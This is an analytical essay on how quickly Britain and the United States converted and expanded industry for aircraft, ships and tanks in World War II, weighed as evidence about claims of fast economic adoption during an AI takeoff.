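# World War II industrial conversion as evidence of how fast an economy can reorganize under pressure

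## What was reorganized, and how long it took

Between the mid-1930s and 1945, Britain and the United States switched much of their manufacturing to weapons. Car firms made aircraft and engines, and governments paid for new factories and shipyards and decided who got scarce metal and machines. British factories made 893 aircraft in 1935 and 26,461 in 1944. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and more than 95,000 in 1944. American shipyards delivered 28 ships to the government's Maritime Commission in 1939 and 1,949 in 1943.

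Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat this episode as evidence about an AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply and begins to transform research, industry or military power. British and American industry reorganized within a few years when the stakes were high enough, and these writers infer that the economy may also adopt AI faster than usual if companies or states are racing one another. They offer this in reply to sceptics, who often doubt that AI could change an economy quickly because firms normally take years to rebuild their plants and routines around a new technology. The inference holds only if the wartime changes were quicker than comparable changes in peacetime, and if the pressure of war made them quicker, rather than, for instance, the idle workers left by the Depression.

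### Lags, conversion and new capacity

An adjustment lag is the time between the arrival of a new technology or demand and the point at which producers have reorganized to use or meet it. During this lag for a new bomber, engineers must settle the design and officials must award the contract. The firm must find or build a plant, buy machine tools (such as lathes and milling machines, which cut or shape metal), and make the tooling (the jigs, dies and fixtures that fit the plant to this one product). Then it has to hire and train workers and fix the faults in the first bombers off the line. Compression is the shortening of such a lag relative to its peacetime length, so claiming it requires a peacetime figure for comparison.

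Conversion means switching an existing plant, with its workforce and management, to a different product. New capacity means plants and shipyards built for war production, whoever managed them. Car firms did both, so the two are easy to confuse. The Ford Motor Company's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was new capacity, because Ford set it up from the start to make B-24 heavy bombers, though it is often treated as the emblem of the car industry's conversion to war. Most of Britain's shadow factories, the government-owned aircraft and engine plants that car and engineering firms ran, were also new capacity. Converted plants are evidence of how far an existing organization can change its work, while new plants are mostly evidence of how fast a state can build, equip and staff a factory.

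Economists use a related idea, the productivity J-curve, to explain why a new technology can take so long to raise measured productivity. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its work for two years. Statisticians count all 100 as labour but don't count the redesign as output, so measured output per worker falls by about a tenth, even though the firm is building something of value. When the redesign later raises output, statisticians record a gain with no visible investment behind it. On this account, the delay consists of real work, which pressure may speed up but cannot eliminate. Wartime conversion has a simpler version of the dip, since a plant that stops to retool delivers nothing while still paying its workers.

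### Britain from 1934

British rearmament began with a report in February 1934, in which a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's defence planning body, set out what the armed forces lacked. A naval programme to fix these deficiencies won approval in November 1935. The government also planned a much larger air force, and to get it sooner the Air Ministry took the deliberate risk of ordering new aircraft types into production before anyone had built and tested a prototype. This saved time, but some of the first production aircraft had faults that a prototype would normally have exposed. The aircraft workforce rose from 30,000 in 1935 to more than 90,000 in 1938.

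Output lagged behind the plans. According to the official quarterly figures in the Central Statistical Office's *Statistical Digest of the War* (1951), British factories made only 511 aircraft in the first quarter of 1938. They made 1,045 in the last quarter of that year and 2,017 in the second quarter of 1939, so production roughly quadrupled in fifteen months, before Britain was at war. The next big jump came in the spring of 1940, as Germany overran France, when output rose from 2,381 aircraft in the first quarter to 3,951 in the second. After 1941 the number of aircraft grew slowly, but factories built larger ones. They delivered 498 heavy bombers in 1941 and 5,507 in 1944. Quarterly output peaked at 7,419 aircraft in early 1944, ten years after the sub-committee's report.

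### The United States from 1937

The expansion of American merchant shipbuilding began with a peacetime subsidy law, the Merchant Marine Act of 1936. According to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress* (1946), only ten American yards could build ocean-going ships in 1937, when the Commission launched a programme of 500 vessels over ten years. The first ships of its own design arrived in 1939. That year, with war approaching, the Commission doubled its schedule from 50 ships a year to 100. By 1941 it had raised the schedule to 400 a year, and the country had 40 yards that could build ocean-going ships. In March 1941 the United States adopted Lend-Lease, under which it supplied the countries fighting the Axis. The Commission's standard designs took too long to build to meet the need that followed, so it added an emergency programme around a simple standard freighter, the Liberty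 ship. Yards delivered the first two in December 1941, after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Early in 1942 President Roosevelt ordered 8 million tons of shipping for that year and 16 million for the next, and the yards exceeded the combined target by more than 3 million tons.

Foreign governments placed the first large orders with the American aircraft industry. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for $25 million. Lockheed, which had yearly revenues of $2–3 million, quickly doubled its workforce. France ordered $2 million worth of engines from Pratt & Whitney the same year and $85 million worth in 1939. The U.S. government began ordering on a large scale in 1940. Monthly production of military aircraft rose from 255 in January 1940 to 2,464 in December 1941 and peaked at 9,086 in March 1944, according to *Aircraft and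 Equipment*, a set of statistical tables on the U.S. Army Air Forces.

### Output year by year

The table below shows the annual figures side by side. The British columns come from the Central Statistical Office, and the American columns come from *Aircraft and Equipment* and the Maritime Commission.

| Year | British aircraft | US military aircraft | British merchant ships (thousand gross tons) | US Maritime Commission ships (thousand deadweight tons) |
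|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 893 | – | – | – |
| 1936 | 1,830 | – | – | – |
| 1937 | 2,218 | – | – | – |
| 1938 | 2,828 | – | – | – |
| 1939 | 7,940 | – | – | 341 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 6,028 | 810 | 638 |
| 1941 | 20,094 | 19,445 | 1,156 | 1,160 |
| 1942 | 23,672 | 47,675 | 1,301 | 8,092 |
| 1943 | 26,263 | 85,433 | 1,204 | 19,271 |
| 1944 | 26,461 | 95,272 | 1,014 | about 16,300 |

The American aircraft figures include Canadian production that the United States financed. Gross tons measure a ship's enclosed space and deadweight tons the weight it can carry, so the two shipping columns can be compared for growth but not for size. The American tonnage for 1944 is the U.S. Maritime Commission's cumulative total minus its figures for the other years. Half-yearly figures, some from its *Report to Congress 1944*, add up to nearly the same amount, about 16.2 million. The fall in tonnage that year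 overstates the decline in shipbuilding, because the yards had moved towards military vessels, which carry little deadweight.

The next table gives each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's. The number in brackets is the doubling time in months at that pace, calculated as 12 × ln 2 / ln(multiple).

| Years | British aircraft | US military aircraft | British merchant ships | US Maritime Commission ships |
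|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–36 | 2.05 (12) | – | – | – |
| 1936–37 | 1.21 (43) | – | – | – |
| 1937–38 | 1.28 (34) | – | – | – |
| 1938–39 | 2.81 (8) | – | – | – |
| 1939–40 | 1.90 (13) | – | – | 1.87 (13) |
| 1940–41 | 1.34 (29) | 3.23 (7) | 1.43 (23) | 1.82 (14) |
| 1941–42 | 1.18 (51) | 2.45 (9) | 1.13 (70) | 6.98 (4) |
| 1942–43 | 1.11 (80) | 1.79 (14) | 0.93 | 2.38 (10) |
| 1943–44 | 1.01 (flat) | 1.12 (76) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

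British aircraft output grew fastest between 1938 and 1939, mostly in peacetime, and American aircraft output grew fastest between 1940 and 1941, almost entirely before the country entered the war. Only American shipping had its fastest year of growth after Pearl Harbor. No series more than doubled in each of three consecutive years.

Counting aircraft understates the later growth, because a four-engined bomber and a trainer each count as one. British output rose 2.4-fold by structure weight between 1941 and 1944, but 1.3-fold by number. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, makes the same point for the United States, where output rose nearly 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight between 1940 and 1944. On average, US output doubled about every year by number and about every nine months by weight.

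British merchant shipbuilding suggests that pressure alone is not enough to make an industry expand quickly. Few industries mattered more to an island under submarine blockade, yet output in its best year, 1942, was only 61 per cent above that of 1940. The yards also had warships to build and merchant ships to repair. They completed 27 destroyers in 1940 and 73 in 1942, and in late February 1941 British ports held 2.6 million gross tons of merchant ships under repair or waiting for it, more than twice what the yards completed that year.

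### When the clock starts

The American economy was far from fully mobilized when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, contrary to a common assumption, according to the economist Field (2025) in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. He calculates that barely 5 per cent of the country's real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by December 1941. Factories had completed only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build in that period, and these were by no means the largest. Little or nothing was rationed except machine tools, and almost all wartime controls were still to come. Field puts the peak of economic mobilization in November 1943. On that reading, the United States went from a nearly undisturbed civilian economy to its maximum effort in 23 months.

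The official tables bear out his shares. They give about 25,500 military aircraft to the end of 1941, or 8.5 per cent of the wartime total, and about 4 per cent of the Maritime Commission's tonnage. (The Commission's own text claims that more than 98 per cent of the tonnage came after Pearl Harbor, but its table implies about 96.)

These are shares of deliveries, though, which come at the end of a long process. Some Army Air Forces equipment took up to two years to produce, so part of what arrived in 1942 and 1943 came from orders placed and construction begun in 1940 and 1941. The number of yards able to build ocean-going ships had already quadrupled by the end of 1941. In 1940 the aircraft industry bought more machine tools than the car industry for the first time. By Field's own estimates, government-owned capital added about 8 per cent to the private stock in American manufacturing in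 1941 and 27 per cent in 1942. Some of the plant that appeared in 1942 was presumably under contract before Pearl Harbor.

Monthly aircraft output grew faster before Pearl Harbor than after it. It rose almost tenfold between January 1940 and December 1941, doubling every seven months, then grew by a factor of 3.7 to its peak in March 1944, doubling every fourteen months. But heavy bomber output grew faster after Pearl Harbor, rising sixteenfold from 94 in December 1941 to 1,509 in March 1944. Trainers, which are simpler to build, fell from nearly half of all aircraft built in 1941 to 8 per cent in 1944.

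US aircraft output peaked 27 months after Pearl Harbor, about four years after the start of 1940, and between five and six years after the foreign orders of 1938. British output peaked four and a half years after the outbreak of war and ten years after the first rearmament plans. Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* begins its account in 1935. It treats the expansion as a response to the rearmament programmes of the later 1930s, and the early war years as a continuation of those programmes.

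An adjustment lag starts when the demand arrives, which for American aircraft was before Pearl Harbor. But 1938 is too early a starting point, since an order for 250 bombers did not require the industry to reorganize. The best single choice is probably 1940, when, according to *The Production Record*, national policy began to demand quantity as well as quality. Counting from 1940 gives a lag of four years, which is still quick for an industry of that size but much longer than the two years counted from Pearl Harbor. The shorter period is more useful for measuring what full pressure adds to a build-up already under way.

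### Growth without reorganization

An industry that starts small enough can also multiply its output without changing much about how it works. British aircraft production doubled between 1935 and 1936 with an increase of 937 aircraft. Between 1941 and 1942 it rose by 3,578 aircraft, but that was only 18 per cent growth. In the United States the largest absolute increase, almost 38,000 aircraft, came in 1943, when the growth rate was 79 per cent, down from 223 per cent in 1941.

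Before 1939, American aircraft firms considered an order for fifty planes large. They made parts in small batches, and highly skilled mechanics assembled each plane from the floor up, adjusting the pieces to fit. Full reorganization meant replacing this method with standard parts, subassemblies and moving lines that less skilled people could work on. One of the earlier moving lines started at North American Aviation's Dallas plant in May 1942, when the country's monthly aircraft output was already fifteen times that of January 1940. According to *The Production Record*, constantly moving lines did not turn out aircraft at rates measured in hours and minutes until 1944. Some firms had changed their methods earlier, and many had begun to subcontract parts of the work. But the years of fastest growth came before the new system was widespread, and much of that growth must have come from adding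 people and floor space.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) puts the industry's employment at no more than 100,000 in January 1940 and about 2.1 million in late 1943. *The Production Record* estimates that between 1940 and 1944 the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold and floor space perhaps twelvefold, subcontractors included. If output by weight grew 45-fold and the workforce sixteenfold, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold. It nevertheless concludes that new techniques mattered more than any other factor. Its ratios alone do not support that, but the conclusion has some merit, because without the new methods the plants could hardly have used so many people who had never built an aeroplane. How much of the gain per worker was real is a separate dispute.

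### What a peacetime comparison would need

Showing that the emergency shortened the time these changes took would require a comparison with peacetime changes of the same kind and similar scale, timed between the same start and end points. For conversion, the nearest case is a 1930s car plant changing over to a new model, timed from the decision to full output, although that is a much smaller change than switching from cars to aircraft engines. For new capacity, it would be a commercial factory, timed from contract to full output. The comparison would also have to include cost and quality, because a firm that halves its lead time by paying double or accepting more faults has not simply become quicker.

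The liner *America*, the first ship on the Maritime Commission's list, provides one documented lead time from the 1930s. According to Mercogliano's *The United States Merchant Shipping Offensive During the Second World War*, the Newport News yard launched her the day before Germany invaded Poland, almost a year after laying her keel. A launched liner still needs months of fitting out, so she took at least a year to build. The first Liberty ships took around 35 weeks. But *America* was a passenger flagship of more than 35,000 tons and the Liberty was a plain freighter, so most of the difference probably reflects the type of ship rather than the war.

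The Commission's two programmes make a somewhat better comparison. The peacetime programme began in 1937 and delivered its first ships about two years later, in 1939. The emergency programme began in 1941 and delivered its first ships by the end of that year. The lag roughly halved within the same organization and industry. But the second programme also had advantages unrelated to urgency, since the Commission now had four years' experience and several times as many yards. Urgency did lead to the choice of a simpler ship. Emory Land, the Commission's chairman, credited the pre-war programme with having revived American shipbuilding in time. He had an obvious interest in that judgement, but the number of yards supports it.

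## Converting car plants to war production

Even the American car industry's yearly model change took a great deal of tooling. According to Clark's *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (1942), the industry could have freed 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics by skipping its 1942 models. Converting a plant to weapons was a much bigger job. It required tooling for a product that few of these mechanics had seen before, and it also meant replacing or rearranging machine tools, suppliers and routines that mostly stayed the same in a model change.

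### From order to output

Conversion began with an order for a specific product. In a public debate in March 1942, General Motors president C. E. Wilson complained that companies could not start until Congress had voted the money and somebody held a piece of paper entitling them to go ahead (*Debate; Reuther Plan*, 1942). The company then needed drawings, because car companies mostly made weapons that others had designed. Drawings left out much of what the designers knew. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines under licence, its engineers adopted most of Pratt & Whitney's production methods, and experienced men from that firm came to Detroit to teach them, according to Time's *Production Fact Fancy*.

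Production engineers next divided the making of each part into operations, the individual cutting, drilling and grinding steps, and assigned each operation to a machine. In *Conversion for War*, Geschelin (1942) compared the Allison aircraft engine with the Cadillac car engine. The Allison connecting rod took 93 operations and the Cadillac rod 25. The crankshafts were closer, at 80 and 62. The Allison cylinder block had 17 pieces and the Cadillac block only one. With one machine per operation, a Cadillac connecting-rod line had only about a quarter of the machines needed to make the Allison rod, even if all of them could do the new work.

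Once car production stopped, a firm could clear its factory floor for war work. The Hudson Motor Car Company stripped the car equipment from a section of one plant and moved in rows of machines to make aircraft parts. Many were old car-making machines that Hudson's engineers had adapted, according to the caption of Detroit Public Library's *Hudson plant after conversion to war production*. Machines that one firm could not use might also be needed by another. According to the official bulletin Victory (1942), Ernest Kanzler, who ran the automotive branch of the new War Production Board, was checking the whole industry in February 1942 for critically needed metal-working machines.

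Whether a machine could stay in a converted plant depended largely on how specialized it was. A machine built to drill all the holes in one engine block at once is of little use for any other part, but a general-purpose machine can do new work once fitted with a different cutter and a fixture to hold the new part. In July 1942 workers at General Motors' Fisher Body division switched a drill from diesel crankcases to gun housings in 19 minutes, according to the caption of Detroit Public Library's *Workers operating radial drill at Fisher Body Division plant* (1942). The photograph comes from the archives of the industry's own wartime council, which had an incentive to pick a flattering case. The 19 minutes also exclude the slower work of designing and making the new fixture, which toolmakers had already done.

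Trial runs then exposed problems the engineers had missed. Clark writes that Ford's first test runs of aircraft engines in 1941 showed how hard carmakers found it to meet aviation's narrow tolerances. Even when a line ran well, the armed forces could change the design. Wilson stressed in the debate that combat experience kept changing what they wanted from an aircraft, and a change to a single part could require a new die or fixture. Carmakers were used to designs that stayed fixed for at least a model year.

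The documented cases from 1940 and 1941 took most of a year. Packard agreed in September 1940 to make the Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engine in its Detroit works, and ran the first engines on test in August 1941. Ford broke ground for its Pratt & Whitney engine plant in the autumn of 1940, and *Time* did not expect production there before the following August. Chrysler built a tank arsenal at Warren, Michigan, in ten months and was shipping tanks by September 1941, according to WardsAuto's *Victory Garden*. Only Packard converted an existing plant, and it still needed a great deal of new machinery. Three cases with different products and end points are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that old car plants got into production sooner than new ones. Construction was probably not the slowest step, since firms had to wait for machine tools and make the tooling in either case.

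### Five hundred planes a day

In the autumn of 1940 the government wanted the car industry to help the aircraft firms, not replace them. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who now directed defence production, told 69 industry leaders in Detroit that they would make parts for 12,000 new bombers, as Time's *Aircraft Big Bill Speaks* reported. In December Walter Reuther, a former toolmaker who headed the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union, made a much bolder proposal. He wanted the industry to build 500 fighters a day on idle machines.

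Reuther (1940) told radio listeners in *Speeches; Aircraft Production* that the car industry worked at only half its maximum capacity over a year, and that its tool and die workers were also partly idle. Under his plan, firms would skip the 1942 models to free toolmakers to make new tooling for the basic machines the firms already had. They would pool equipment and labour across the industry as if it were one company. A board of nine, with equal numbers from government, management and labour, would supervise production. Reuther thought the first aircraft could fly within six months, though some of the two dozen or so engineers and toolmakers who went over the plan with him thought it would take seven.

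He did not ask the firms to stop making cars, and this was a weakness in the plan. The unused half of capacity was an average over the year. Some of it presumably came from lines that ran below full speed or closed for a season, and a firm could not have used such a line to build aircraft between batches of cars without retooling it twice.

Federal production experts rejected Reuther's plan within two weeks. They doubted that the industry could get enough machine tools or aluminium, and pointed out that the government had already allotted car plants to other defence work, according to the Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941). The aircraft makers' trade association also objected. Its president, John Jouett, scaled up the labour and floor space needed to build one aircraft by hand to 500 a day, and got absurdly large totals. Clark considers this unfair, because Reuther meant to use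 the car industry's methods, which need far less labour and space. But nobody had yet shown that those methods would work for aircraft, and fast-moving aircraft lines were still more than three years away.

When Reuther finally met Knudsen in March 1941, they largely agreed about wings and fuselages but disagreed about engines. Knudsen insisted that only a very small percentage of the industry's existing plant could make aircraft-engine parts. Reuther suggested that they walk through a car factory together and sort the machines into usable and unusable, but Knudsen said he had no authority to take him into one. They agreed to work from the drawings of a single engine instead, but later gave conflicting accounts of who was supposed to supply them. Ten months later, Reuther still had not received the drawings.

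Estimates of how much of the industry's equipment would serve varied widely.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Share usable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1940 | Car industry, as reported by Alex Taub | 10–15% | Facilities available for defence work |
| October 1941 | Alex Taub, an automotive engineer | 50%, in some areas perhaps 70% | Facilities, once car output was being cut |
| March 1942 | Walter Reuther | 85% | Machines in Ford's aircraft-engine plant of a kind that car plants also had |

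These figures measure different things. Clark dismisses the argument over percentages as nonsense because the armed forces had not said what they wanted the industry to make. If the army had ordered millions of trucks, the industry could have used practically every machine, but machine guns or cartridge brass would have been much harder to make.

Reuther's figure of 85 per cent was disputed as soon as he offered it. He had listed the machines in Ford's engine plant the Saturday before the March debate, and he argued that a lathe or gear cutter was the same kind of machine whichever engine it served. Geschelin, who attended as a technical journalist, answered that machines with the same name differed in size, so an Allison aircraft crankshaft needed a different lathe from a Cadillac one. Reuther agreed that the car lathe was too small for the aircraft part, and said the larger lathe was among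 the 15 per cent of machines that firms would have to buy. His figure is therefore best read as an upper limit, since it counted kinds of machine without checking every size.

The target of 500 a day was far too high. In March 1944, its best month, the country built about 290 military aircraft a day, though many were much heavier than fighters. Wilson also pointed out that the armed forces needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft, and that Reuther had proposed building more of one type than the President's 1943 quota for all types.

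The manufacturers' estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of their tools could be reused looks too low. By early 1942 Geschelin, who was critical of Reuther's figures, was describing car plants that were converting with virtually no new machine tools. That October, *Tank Engines (M4 Sherman) Made on Converted Equipment* (Rogan, 1942), by an executive of the engine maker Continental Motors, described the company's tank-engine production. Neither account includes a count of tools across the industry, and there seems to be no reliable figure for the share reused after civilian car production stopped. It was probably well above 15 per cent overall and varied greatly with the product.

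The need for the machines changed between Knudsen's refusals and Taub's testimony, though the machines hardly did. Donald Nelson, then a senior supply official, predicted in 1941 that once people saw the size of the new defence programme, their ideas about using old machines instead of buying new ones would "completely change". An adapted car lathe that works slowly is a good choice if a proper one is a year away, but not if it will arrive next month. The share of a plant that can be converted therefore depends partly on how much inefficiency its owner, or the customer, will accept.

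### Why the cars kept coming

American firms made more civilian cars in 1941 than in any previous year except one. Three large companies earned about $431 million in the first nine months of that year, more than in all of 1940. Wilson said that General Motors had done its car business "with our left hand" while taking whatever defence work it could get.

The historian Barton Bernstein argued that the industry resisted conversion. Automobile and American Life's *World War II and the American Automobile Industry* (2015) takes up this view, calling the change neither voluntary nor expedient. The profits support that view to some extent. Clark, writing at the time, spreads the blame more widely. The army and navy had not ordered enough to require wholesale conversion, the President still favoured "guns and butter", and the public wanted new cars, as did many workers. When the price administrator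 Leon Henderson ordered car output cut by half in late 1941, union statisticians expected 100,000 to 150,000 layoffs by January, and the union was as alarmed as the managers.

Competition gave each firm another reason to wait. A company that converted alone would have left its dealers with nothing to sell while its rivals took their customers. Reuther's pooling scheme would have required it to share engineering secrets with those rivals. Even a patriotic manager could reasonably have preferred that all the firms convert together.

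Government orders ended civilian car production in early 1942. The government banned sales of new cars from 2 January, according to Evening Post's *Turning Over to War* (1942). Two days later Henderson ordered the industry to stop civilian production from 1 February, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*. The last passenger cars came off the lines on 11 February, and civilian truck production ran until the end of May, according to The Twentieth Century's *1942*. Two days after the last cars were built, the War Production Board called in trade press editors to explain why industry must convert and how to do it, at a conference published as War Production Board's *Converting Industry* (1942).

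The order meant that a firm could no longer profit by delaying conversion and no longer took a risk by converting first. It also freed floor space, machines and toolmakers that had been unavailable for defence contracts while cars were selling. Workers were the first to suffer, because a plant had little for them to do once its old line was torn out. *War Industries* reported that in January Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million to support people put out of work by conversion.

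The order was only one cause of what followed. Pearl Harbor brought money and very large military orders within the same few weeks, and without them the firms' plants would have stood empty. Ford, Chrysler and Packard had also spent the previous year learning how to make engines and tanks.

### What the industry made

After six months of war, the Automotive Council for War Production, which the manufacturers had formed in December 1941, reported war orders of $14 billion. It estimated that this equaled the value of 15 million cars and trucks, or three years of peacetime production. Time reported that the council's members had undertaken to build 75 per cent of the country's aircraft engines, 40 per cent of its tanks, more than a third of its machine guns and all the army's motor vehicles. These were orders rather than deliveries, and the council was promoting its own industry. Car firms are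 commonly said to have delivered about $29 billion of war goods between 1940 and 1945, roughly a fifth of American war production.

Much of the car industry's war output came from new plants rather than converted ones. Chrysler's arsenal, which made more than 25,000 tanks, was newly built, as was Willow Run. A list of 1944 contractors in Thorpe's *US automobile conversion for war production, 1944, 1950* also marks the Buick and Dodge plants in Chicago, which made aircraft engines, as new construction. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the government paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting plants for aircraft work. The industry's total is therefore better evidence of what car firms could do with public money and new buildings than of what their old factories could do.

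Trucks suited the old car plants best because they were close to the firms' normal product. Machine guns also turned out well, although they had looked unpromising in 1941. According to WardsAuto, four General Motors divisions that ordinarily made products such as spark plugs, refrigerators and steering gear mass-produced the Browning .30-calibre gun. Like a refrigerator, a machine gun consists of small metal parts that a factory makes in very large numbers to a settled design.

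Complete aircraft were the war product least suited to the car firms. A wartime pamphlet, *Production Goes to War*, put a bomber at more than 30,000 different parts and over 100,000 hours of work. Aircraft production also had little use for body presses, which were among the most expensive equipment in a car plant. Wilson told the March debate that very few of General Motors' heavy body presses could shape wings or fuselages. This was awkward for Reuther's side, because he and Knudsen had disagreed little about those parts a year earlier.

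### British car firms and the Churchill tank

British car firms divided their work in much the same way. They went on making motor vehicles in their existing plants, now for the armed forces, while most of the large firms also ran separate aircraft or engine factories. According to Commercial Motor's *Our Industry's Contribution to Victory*, their dealings with the army went back to 1934, when an officer planning a vehicle depot at Chilwell wrote to the heads of the industry and some of them took War Office staff into their works. Army lorries were similar enough to commercial ones that making them hardly tested the firms' ability to convert.

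Tanks were harder to make, although British officials had assumed that car firms would be good at them because they understood engines and transmissions. In 1940, after the army had left nearly 700 tanks in France and a German invasion of Britain looked likely, Vauxhall, General Motors' British subsidiary, took on the development of a heavy infantry tank, later named the Churchill. The government ordered production while the tank was still only a design. Vauxhall delivered the first tanks in mid-1941, about a year after taking on the job, and they broke down constantly. It issued them with a printed notice admitting that it knew of defects, had been told not to delay production to fix them, and would correct them later. Workshops then had to rebuild many of the early tanks, though improved versions fought until the end of the war.

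Vauxhall took a year to get a heavy tank from design to delivery, which is very fast, but it did so partly by delivering the tank before doing the usual tests. It took considerably longer to produce a tank that crews could rely on. Britain may still have been right to accept that in 1940, when a bad tank was better than none.

### What carried over

Car plants could easily reuse their buildings, once workers had cleared them, and their general-purpose machine tools of the right size. They could not reuse most of the special machines, large presses and tooling that had made car production cheap. The more closely a firm had fitted its machinery to one car, the less of that machinery it could use for anything else.

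Parts of the car industry's supplier networks carried over to war production. A parts maker with a good machine shop could make gun or engine components, as the General Motors divisions did. Before the war, commercial rivalry had kept such firms apart more than technology had. After Pearl Harbor, the Automotive Council persuaded manufacturers to share information and resources, according to EBSCO.

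The car firms' most valuable asset was probably their production engineers. They knew how to divide a complicated product into thousands of simple operations, design the tooling for each and keep the parts arriving in the right order. They could do this for a gun or an engine once its makers had taught them its peculiarities. Unlike the presses, they could also work outside the car plants. During 1941 the car firms preferred to lend their organization and engineers to new factories designed for war production, which let them keep making cars in the old ones.

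## Building new aircraft factories

When car firms took on aircraft work, governments usually put it in new buildings, partly because aircraft were so large. The B-24 bomber that Ford made at Willow Run had a wingspan of 110 feet. Few car plants had enough clear floor between their columns to assemble such an aircraft, and they rarely had a runway. Ford's main building at Willow Run had 2.5 million square feet of floor, according to a local newspaper article by Sherman. Ford also built a 1,484-acre airport with six runways next to the building, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum.

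Aircraft firms also worked with different materials. Car makers stamped steel bodies between heavy matched dies, while aircraft firms had begun to build all-metal monoplanes from thin sheets of light alloy, mostly riveted by hand. Ritchie explains that the move to all-metal monoplanes forced British aircraft firms to develop new processes and types of machine tool. *Shadow factories, shallow skills?*, a study of work in the British plants, reports that officials still saw an overlap with car making because both industries now worked in metal. Officials also believed that only the managers of mass car production knew how to reach the volumes required.

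Aircraft engines were small enough to build in car plants, but they were still difficult to make because, like other aircraft work, they involved tight tolerances (small permitted errors in size) and designs that kept changing.

### Willow Run

By the usual account, Ford decided in early 1941 to build complete bombers, after its production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited Consolidated Aircraft, the B-24's designer, in San Diego. Workers began clearing trees from the factory site on 28 March, according to *Land cleared for Ford's Willow Run plant*. The table lists what followed.

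| Stage | Date | Months after clearing began |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing begins | March 1941 | 0 |
| First parts made | September 1941 | 6 |
| Plant dedicated | October 1941 | 7 |
| First complete bomber | August 1942 | 17 |
| 31 bombers in a month | January 1943 | 22 |
| 190 bombers in a month | June 1943 | 27 |
| One bomber every 63 minutes | March 1944 | 36 |

The monthly output figures come from Sherman, and the peak rate from The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* dates the first bomber to within 14 months of groundbreaking, two or three months earlier than Sherman does. The two accounts may refer to different aircraft, since Ford could have assembled its earliest one partly from Consolidated's parts.

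At one bomber every 63 minutes, two nine-hour shifts on 26 days would produce about 450 a month. Ford built 2,685 bombers between September 1944, when it reached its 6,000th, and May 1945, when production ended, or little more than 300 a month. The 650 a month by the end of 1944 given in The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941* therefore cannot be actual output. Some of the plant's bombers left by truck as kits for other firms to assemble in Tulsa and Fort Worth, according to The Henry Ford's *B-24 Bomber in Flight, Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*.

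Ford dedicated the plant seven months after clearing began. The plant finished its first bomber 10 months after the dedication, and its output reached 31 a month after 15 months, 190 after 20 and its peak after 29. Construction therefore took about a fifth of the three years from the start of clearing to peak output, or somewhat more if builders were still finishing parts of the plant after the dedication. Monthly output doubled about every two months in the first half of 1943, and then about every seven months until the peak.

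Much of the delay came from how Ford chose to build the aircraft. Its engineers divided the bomber into large sections and designed special machinery for each. Sherman describes a 70-foot fixture that held the centre section of the wing while machines performed nearly 100 operations on it. He says this took hours, compared with 19 days and 10,000 man-hours at Consolidated. The comparison overstates Ford's advantage because it leaves out the time spent designing and making the fixture, but Ford clearly saved a lot of time on each wing.

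Tooling of this kind is worth building only if the part stays the same. The army issued eight design changes to the B-24 between September 1940 and December 1941, before Ford had completed a single plane, and further changes delayed or even stopped production after the plant opened, according to The Washtenaw Voice. Ford also cut its dies in steel, as it did for cars, which made the design harder to change, according to the Detroit Historical Society's *Willow Run*. Toolmakers have to rework or replace a steel die before the press can make a new shape, while a mechanic working by hand can trim a sheet to a new line the same day.

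Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited the plant to find out why it was delivering so few bombers. Ford's president, Edsel Ford, and his managers blamed the design changes. According to The Henry Ford, Truman was unimpressed and wanted finished bombers. The managers' complaint was fair, but they had also chosen the production method that made changes most expensive, even though the bomber's design was still changing.

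The location caused other delays. Willow Run was about 30 miles west of Detroit, and Ford, the federal government and some local officials had assumed workers would commute. But the distance put off many Detroit car workers, and there was little housing near the plant. The long journey and poor lodgings also gave new workers reasons to leave, and the armed forces were drafting the young men. The plant eventually employed 42,331 people, by Sherman's figure, about 15,000 of them women. Few are likely to have built aircraft before, so each time a worker left, a supervisor had to train another beginner.

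By 1944 most of these problems had eased. Ford had paid for the dies and fixtures and corrected them, and the workers had learned their jobs. The Army Air Forces had learned to keep a design fixed for a batch of aircraft and make urgent changes afterwards at separate modification centres. This suited Ford's methods much better, because the dies that had been hard to alter could now turn out thousands of identical parts. Willow Run became the country's largest producer of B-24s and made 8,685 in all.

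### The British shadow factories

Britain had brought car firms into aircraft production five years earlier, and the immediate reason was a budget change. The government wanted its 1936 expansion plan, Scheme F, finished by the end of March 1939, so officials moved £12 million of planned spending into earlier years without working out what it would buy. Ritchie quotes a description of this as "a species of crazy finance". The new sums implied about 4,000 aircraft in 1937 instead of 3,000. Sir Christopher Bullock, the Air Ministry's senior civil servant, thought the existing industry could not make that many, and proposed using car firms that planners had set aside for wartime. Officials also valued the new plants as a reserve for war, which was the plants' main purpose from 1938.

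The state owned the factories and bore nearly all the risk. A minister told Parliament in November 1936 that the Air Ministry would pay for labour and materials as well as the buildings and plant (Hansard, 1936). According to Hansard (1937), a firm received a management fee of £5,000 for an airframe plant, and £20,000 or £24,000 for an engine plant, in the first year, while it was building and equipping its factory. Once production began, the fee was £200 or £225 per airframe and £75 per engine, plus a share of any savings below an agreed cost. For the 1,000 Battle bombers that the Austin Motor Company built, the production fees would have come to £200,000 or slightly more.

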